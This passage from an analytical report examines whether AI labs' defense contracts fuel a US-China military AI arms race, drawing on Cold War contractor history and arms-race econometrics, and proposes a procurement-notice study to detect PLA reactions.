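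The biggest jump in orders also had an obvious cause outside the industry, the Korean War. Military aircraft production rose from 3,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1953. Contractors could lobby to keep the money coming, but CSBA's *The US Defense Industrial Base* argues that the war and the decision to contain Soviet power made a large peacetime arms industry more or less unavoidable.

On balance, domestic interests strongly influenced what the United States built and how long it kept building, but the military services mattered more than the companies. That should make critics of the AI labs cautious. If the Cold War is a guide, the Pentagon's own ambitions will affect how much military AI it buys more than any OpenAI policy paper will.

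### How the labs use the Chinese threat

The labs invoke China when they lobby Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples, many from letters that companies sent the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing an AI plan. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that companies and politicians use fear of losing a race to justify dropping safety rules.

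In its letter, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic backed the goal of maintaining American "dominance". It asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that an electricity shortage could force developers overseas, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

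The method is older than these letters. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Abiri shows that the threat is useful to the companies, but not that it is false. Chinese labs are close behind American ones, and a company can profit from a true warning. Abiri also groups Anthropic with the others, although Anthropic's letter urged federal agencies to build up the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly for security risks. A company trying to escape all oversight would not want that.

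The requests in the letters are more revealing. A Cold War contractor that warned about Soviet bombers usually wanted to sell the Air Force a plane. In Abiri's account, the labs' requests mostly concern regulation, electricity and wider use of AI, so they can profit from fear of China even if the Pentagon buys nothing from them. The same fear helps Chinese companies. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, partly to support its own industry.

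AI labs do sometimes warn about adversaries while making a weapons deal. On December 4, 2024, as OpenAI was forming its partnership with Anduril, Sam Altman appeared on television with Anduril's head and said that America had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology too.

### Threats that outsiders cannot check

The comparison with the missile gap is strongest on evidence. In 1960, a senator who doubted the Air Force's forecast could not count Soviet missiles, and the people who claimed to know the number often had budgets at stake. Satellites largely settled the argument within about a year.

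Some claims about the Chinese AI threat are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, so outsiders would soon notice if a lab exaggerated their quality. But the PLA's systems are as hard to inspect as the Pentagon's, and the labs hold much of the best evidence about Chinese misuse of their own products. When Anthropic reports that Chinese hackers used Claude, outsiders mostly have to trust its interpretation of its own records.

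The Pentagon has also hired the labs to help it identify threats. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of contract records that The Intercept obtained, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", including forecasts of the dangers of their own future models. The justification given in the contracts is the need "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the institute calls the arrangement a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments.

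That objection is sound, but the alternative has a drawback, because the labs know more than anyone else about what the next models will be able to do, just as the Air Force knew a lot about missiles. The labs' forecasts could also be biased in either direction. A lab that wants to sell a model to the military has reason to play down its faults, and a lab that wants funding for defenses has reason to stress what rivals could do with a similar model. The disagreement among the agencies in 1960 was useful because their interests differed. It would help if the Pentagon got forecasts from people with no model to sell and published more of the assumptions behind them.

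### How much money the labs make from the Pentagon

The comparison with Cold War contractors is weakest on how much the companies depend on government money. The government bought most of what the aerospace industry made, according to *The Jet Makers*. OpenAI's 2025 defense contract is worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The same annual sum would be about 0.025 percent of revenue for Google's parent company, which takes in about $400 billion a year. xAI differs because SpaceX, which took it over in early 2026, was already a major government contractor.

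These shares leave out the later agreements on classified networks. Even if those were worth several times as much, military sales would still be a small part of OpenAI's or Google's business, and neither company needs an arms race with China to survive.

But a lab that offends the Pentagon can lose more than the value of its contract. Anthropic feared that its dispute would lead to losses many times that value, because civilian customers might leave too. A lab's strongest commercial reason to do military work may therefore be to keep its civilian customers. Here the buyer had power over the supplier, which is the reverse of the usual account of the military-industrial complex.

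The labs could come to depend more on military contracts. In the late 1940s, after its wartime orders disappeared, the aircraft industry as a whole made no profit, and it recovered only as the Cold War got worse. The labs have committed enormous sums to data centers. If civilian demand fell short, a long military contract would look much more attractive, and something like Kurth's follow-on imperative could develop, with expensive computing capacity to keep in use instead of a production line. There seems to be little sign of that while civilian sales are growing this fast.

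Some lab leaders have also publicly asked for AI development to slow down, as Amodei, Altman and Musk did in September 2026. The head of Boeing in 1960 would have been very unlikely to ask for fewer missiles. Some of these leaders may be partly motivated by self-interest, since a slowdown suits companies that are already ahead, particularly if it comes with chip controls that keep China behind. Still, a company that depended on the race for its income would be taking a large risk by calling for restraint. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejected a slowdown, so on this question the Pentagon was more eager to race than some of its suppliers.

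### An American buildup without a Chinese reaction

If domestic interests drive arms buildups, the contracts that OpenAI and Google sign could speed up American military AI even if the PLA ignored them all, because each successful product creates officers who rely on it, company staff who support it and officials who want the next version. In Richardson's equations, g would rise while l stayed at zero. The claim that the labs accelerate a race with China would then be false, but critics like Khlaaf would still object to the faster adoption of AI in targeting and command, because their objections never depended on Beijing's reaction.

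The labs' warnings about China could also make Washington more sensitive to what the PLA does. If officials hear every month that China is about to overtake America, a routine Chinese purchase may be enough to justify a new American program. The United States would then be reacting to China as people with something to sell had helped to describe it, as it did with the Soviet Union during the missile gap.

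Evangelista's account suggests a worse possibility, in which American companies and officers push for new military AI for their own reasons and Chinese leaders then order the PLA to match it. The PLA's response to the Third Offset Strategy looks a little like this. But the Soviet parallel is imperfect because China has hundreds of private companies competing for military AI contracts, and their managers also have reason to tell the PLA that the Americans are ahead. Pressure for military AI could therefore come from companies in China too, not only from its leaders, and suppliers in each country could cite the other's sales to promote their own.

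If domestic interests matter this much, Chinese restraint would do less to slow the Pentagon than it would under the spiral model. The United States kept adding warheads after the 1972 treaty had removed the main reason for them. An agreement with Beijing on military AI could likewise leave American programs running unless the agreement specifically covered them and Congress stopped funding them.

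## How an action-reaction cycle could be detected

The United States and China have almost certainly both expanded their military AI since 2023. This isn't evidence that either country is reacting to the other, because commercial AI has been getting better and cheaper the whole time, and any large military would want more of it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of American military AI rises from 100 to 130, 169 and 220 over three years, while China's rises from 50 to 65, 85 and 110. Both grow by 30 percent a year, so they are perfectly correlated. But if each military is just buying whatever its country's companies bring out, China's index would have reached 110 even if the American one had stayed at 100. An unexpected American jump, unrelated to new technology, would help to show whether China is reacting. If the American index rose to 200 instead of 169 in the second year,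 and China's then reached 125 instead of 110 in the third, China was probably reacting.

### What tests of military spending found

Richardson tested his equations on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which he took as support for the model. But the same growth could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, as the economist Ron Smith points out, or from both sides responding to a third country.

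Later researchers used stricter tests. In a common one, they check whether a country's past spending improves a forecast of its rival's spending that already uses the rival's own past spending. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied this kind of test to twelve pairs of spending records that scholars commonly treated as arms races. In most pairs, the two sides' spending was independent. Where they found a connection, Richardson's equations didn't describe it well.

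Cusack and Ward (1981), in *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic*, found that an arms-race model poorly explained the three countries' military budgets from 1949 to 1978. Domestic politics and economics better explained the two superpowers' budgets. In a 1988 grant summary on Grantome, researchers called it surprising that statistical tests had found so little hard evidence of the superpowers reacting to each other.

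The American and Soviet governments may have reacted to each other in advance. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, found that the two countries' policies fitted a model in which each government forms rational expectations about what the other will do. If Moscow had allowed for an American increase before it happened, a test that looks for Soviet changes afterward could miss the reaction. The two countries' spending also moved in cycles of different lengths, which makes a reaction harder to detect.

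Studies may also have missed a reaction in spending data for more mundane reasons. Soviet spending was secret, so researchers had to rely on Western estimates. Cusack and Ward found that their results depended heavily on whose estimates they used. A country's military budget is also usually close to the previous year's, which leaves little for a rival's spending to explain. And a country can respond without spending more, for example by buying air defenses instead of tanks.

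Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets after the CIA revised its Soviet figures, but the results could not guide American strategy. He suggested studying particular areas of competition instead of whole budgets. He also wanted models that let each side react at its own speed and make mistakes like the missile gap.

Even a real reaction may not last long enough to measure. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, conclude that the strength of these reactions probably changes over time. India and Pakistan were a rare case with decent evidence of a stable action-reaction pattern, from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Researchers also have to choose a measure, a time lag and control variables, and Smith warns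 that they can keep changing these until the results confirm what they already believed.

These failures suggest that yearly budgets are the wrong place to look for a reaction. They are only weak evidence that the superpowers ignored each other.

*Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026), a study of data from 1989 to 2018, finds that China's military spending largely followed the growth of its economy. A Chinese reaction to OpenAI's contract would be too small to detect in total military spending. *Estimating China’s Defense Spending* (2024) warns that spending outside the official budget is hard to count and that exaggerating the total can worsen security dilemmas.

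Some analysts instead examine history case by case. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) reviewed turning points in American nuclear policy since the late 1960s and concluded that the United States had not been the first cause of an arms race, and that other countries had not matched American restraint. This is a useful check on the assumption that Washington always moves first, but a study of the labs needs a narrower question.

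### Four tests of a Chinese reaction

The narrower question is whether a particular American event changed something particular in the PLA. A researcher could apply four tests:

- **Timing:** the Chinese change follows the event, with enough of a delay for someone to have planned it.
- **Specificity:** the change concerns the same capability, or a way of defeating it. After a contract for AI agents on classified networks, this could mean Chinese agents for staff officers or better methods of corrupting the data that American agents use. More torpedoes would not count.
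- **Attribution:** internal documents or authoritative publications cite the event as a reason for the change.
- **Comparison:** no similar change follows the release of a civilian model or new chip controls.

The PLA's response to AlphaGo meets the first three criteria well, but even here the comparison is difficult because AlphaGo wasn't the only possible influence. In the Hoover Institution essay, Kania writes that Washington's first steps toward a national AI strategy, taken around the same time, also seem to have made Beijing more afraid of falling behind. China's 2017 AI plan therefore can't be attributed to AlphaGo alone.

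The Iran war only partly passes the attribution test because PLA Daily's call for speed was a newspaper commentary. An internal budget request would be better evidence because it would connect the war to a decision, though whoever wrote it would have a reason to exaggerate the American threat.

A reaction could be real and still fail one of these tests. For example, the PLA might never record why it moved a deadline, or might keep that record secret. The comparison test matters most for the labs, since Chinese officers have reacted to civilian AI before.

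### What outsiders can see of the PLA

Researchers have seven main indicators. The lags below are rough, and secrecy can make any of them longer.

| Indicator | What is public | Lag | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | Unclassified requests and awards, many with prices or deadlines | Months | The PLA buys its most sensitive systems in secret and can change how much it publishes |
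| Budgets | A yearly defense total, with no figure for AI | A year or more | Some military spending falls outside the total |
| New units | Major reorganizations; smaller units turn up in papers and news reports | Years | Planning may have begun long before the American event |
| Doctrine | Speeches, white papers and articles | Weeks for articles, years for doctrine | Writers promote ideas they already favored |
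| Exercises | Selected reports and footage in state media | Months or years | The PLA chooses what foreigners see |
| Patents and papers | Unclassified research | One to two years for papers, often 18 months for patents | Much of the research never reaches a soldier |
| Contracts with Chinese AI firms | Award notices and company statements | Months | Firms may exaggerate to win customers, or keep quiet to avoid American sanctions |

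The date of a new unit can be especially misleading. In April 2024 the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created several new forces, including an Information Support Force. If it had done this a year later, people would probably have linked the change to the labs' defense work.

Demonstrations are hard to interpret too. When CETC's record was a swarm of 200 drones, the Chinese drone company Ehang had already flown 1,374 in a display, but that didn't mean Ehang had the better weapon. Kania warns that observers can't judge a swarm's autonomy by its size, and that many early military uses of AI would improve existing equipment in ways that are hard to see from outside. Some disclosures may also be deliberate. News of the 912 Project, a classified program for AI-enabled submarines, appeared in the English-language press, which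 Kania suggests may have been a signal to foreigners.

Papers can make long-running research look like a sudden change. Some Chinese military AI research goes back to a state technology program that began supporting AI in the late 1980s, so a paper from 2027 may belong to a project that started long before OpenAI was founded.

Procurement notices are the best of these indicators because they are numerous and dated, and they describe particular tools. The PLA published them partly to reach companies that had never worked with it. But Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer online, and they don't cite individual ones because the documents are sensitive. Although they invite questions about their sources, other researchers can't easily check the work, and anyone who wants to extend it will need to save new notices as they appear.

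The study by Probasco and colleagues also can't be used directly for the specificity test, because they decided not to count requests by technique or military task. Some requests were too vague, and others covered several tasks. If notices become rarer, it will be unclear whether the PLA is buying less or just publishing less.

### The American autonomy budget

A researcher also needs to know what the United States actually did, and the most dramatic American figure is misleading. A Pentagon research and development document found by DefenseScoop does show a requested increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much.

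The 242-fold increase in the Pentagon's autonomy request presumably overstates the growth in planned spending, because some of the money was in other accounts before. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" money for all unmanned efforts, including purchases, training and upkeep.

Congress also looks unlikely to approve most of it. According to Breaking Defense, $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that by November 23 Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill, *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion for the group. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the group would get about $4 billion,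 which is 18 times its 2026 budget but 7 percent of the request.

The final figure could be higher. Emil Michael said in June that the Pentagon would prioritize cheap drones if reconciliation failed and would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to pay for them (Kristen Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Even money that Congress approves can take a long time to reach suppliers. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after that law passed.

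Beijing might react to the request anyway. A Fudan University study cited the jump to $55 billion in June, so Chinese analysts knew about it within weeks. If PLA planners took the number at face value, they could respond to drones the Pentagon never buys, much as American planners once responded to missiles the Soviets hadn't built. A researcher who finds a Chinese drone program that began in late 2026 should therefore consider this request as a cause before considering the labs' work.

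### A study of four events

A study could look for reactions to four events that are large enough to test: OpenAI's partnership with Anduril in December 2024, the four lab contracts of July 2025, Anthropic's exclusion and the use of Claude in Iran in March 2026, and the classified-network agreements of May 2026.

1. **Write down the predictions first.** Seven indicators and four events allow 28 comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and they are independent, there is a 76 percent chance of at least one. The researcher should therefore choose a main indicator in advance, and procurement notices are the obvious choice.
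2. **Collect the notices.** The collection should run from January 2023 to at least the end of 2028 and include archived copies of notices that have since disappeared.
3. **Sort them by capability.** People who can't see the dates put each notice into one of three groups: tools like those the labs supply, such as language models for staff work and targeting; Chinese chips and servers; and AI with little connection to either, such as sonar software.
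4. **Set a baseline.** The notices from January 2023 to October 2024 give a forecast for each group, with an allowance for seasonal buying. November and December 2024 are left out because Meta and Anthropic announced their defense work in November.
5. **Compare the forecast with what happened.** The first window is the six months after each event, since many PLA requests gave suppliers only three to six months. A second window of two years would catch slower reactions. The March and May 2026 events are so close together that they should count as one.
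6. **Remove general growth.** The researcher checks whether tools like the labs' grew faster than the unrelated group.
7. **Repeat this for the comparison events.** These could include the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the wider chip controls of October 2023 and the ban on H20 sales in April 2025. The first two come from before the labs' main defense deals, which makes them cleaner. The baseline for each should leave out the months right after it.
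8. **Look for reasons.** The researcher reads the notices and PLA publications from each window for references to the labs, the war, chips or civilian models.

In an example that again uses invented numbers, the forecast for the period after the lab events is 100 notices for tools like the labs', and the PLA publishes 150, or 1.5 times the forecast. For the unrelated group, the forecast is 400 notices and the actual number is 480, or 1.2 times the forecast. The number of notices for tools like the labs' is therefore 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times what general growth would explain.

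If the same calculation gives 1.20 after the comparison events, the contracts add only about 4 percent, compared with about 23 percent if it gives 1.02. With 100 notices expected, chance alone could easily move the count by 10, so this study could detect only a large reaction.

Counting procurement notices also wouldn't show whether the PLA is buying the same things faster. Researchers should record how long suppliers are given to deliver, because shorter deadlines would be acceleration even if orders didn't increase.

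The biggest problem with the study is that other major events happened close to the labs' defense deals, which makes it hard to tell what China was reacting to. Washington announced new chip controls in the same week as the OpenAI–Anduril partnership, and DeepSeek released R1 a month later. Trump reopened H20 sales in the same month as the four lab contracts. In spring 2026, the Iran war, Anthropic's Mythos and the $55 billion request all came within about two months. March is particularly hard to interpret because the Pentagon was punishing a lab while the war showed what that lab's model could do.

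Sorting orders by capability would separate some of the possible causes. New chip controls should mainly increase orders for Chinese processors, and the $55 billion request should mainly affect drones. But R1 would increase orders for the same language tools as a reaction to OpenAI's defense work would, and no choice of dates can separate the two effects. For early 2025, the researcher would have to rely on the reasons given in the notices and articles.

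The strongest evidence for the spiral position would be a rise in procurement notices for tools like the labs' that follows the contracts, exceeds the rise after the comparison events and comes with PLA texts that cite the labs' work. If notices stayed near the forecast for two years after May 2026, that would count against the position, though secret purchases could still hide a reaction. A flat result today would be much weaker evidence, because in the earlier example with Richardson's equations, China made only about 6 percent of its eventual response in the first year.

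The independence position is best supported if every group stays near its forecast after every kind of event. A clear departure from forecast after any American action, whether a contract or a chip rule, would count against it. People who think chips and civilian models matter more should expect departures after the comparison events and little change after the contracts. They would be wrong if the contracts had the larger effect.

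All these estimates would be too low if the PLA anticipated the labs' defense work and reacted early. If PLA planners concluded in January 2024, when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, that the labs would soon be working for the Pentagon, the baseline already includes some of their reaction.

### What each position predicts

The predictions for budgets and exercises are the least useful, since outsiders see so little of either.

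| Indicator | Spiral | Independence | Chip controls and civilian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | More requests or shorter deadlines for tools like the labs', after their contracts | Growth close to the 2023–24 trend | Jumps after chip controls or civilian releases, including orders for Chinese chips |
| Budgets | Extra money for military AI after 2025, probably hidden in the total | Growth that follows the economy and the five-year plans | More state money for chips, much of it outside the defense budget |
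| New units | Units to copy or defeat the systems that the labs support | Units that appear on a schedule set before 2025 | Units for cyber defense and for securing computing power |
| Doctrine | Texts that give the labs' military work as a reason to change | Texts that cite Xi's orders, Taiwan and many foreign wars | Texts that cite dependence on American chips or the lead of American models |
| Exercises | Practice against AI-assisted American targeting, beginning after the contracts | A continuation of earlier themes, such as finding ships and submarines | Practice with scarce computing power or under AI-assisted cyberattack |
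| Patents and papers | From 2027, more work on copying or defeating the Pentagon's AI systems | The same topics as in 2023–24 | More work on Chinese chips, efficient models and distillation |
| Contracts with Chinese AI firms | A rise after American labs sign defense contracts | A rise as Chinese firms' own products improve | A rise after new chip controls or impressive American civilian models |
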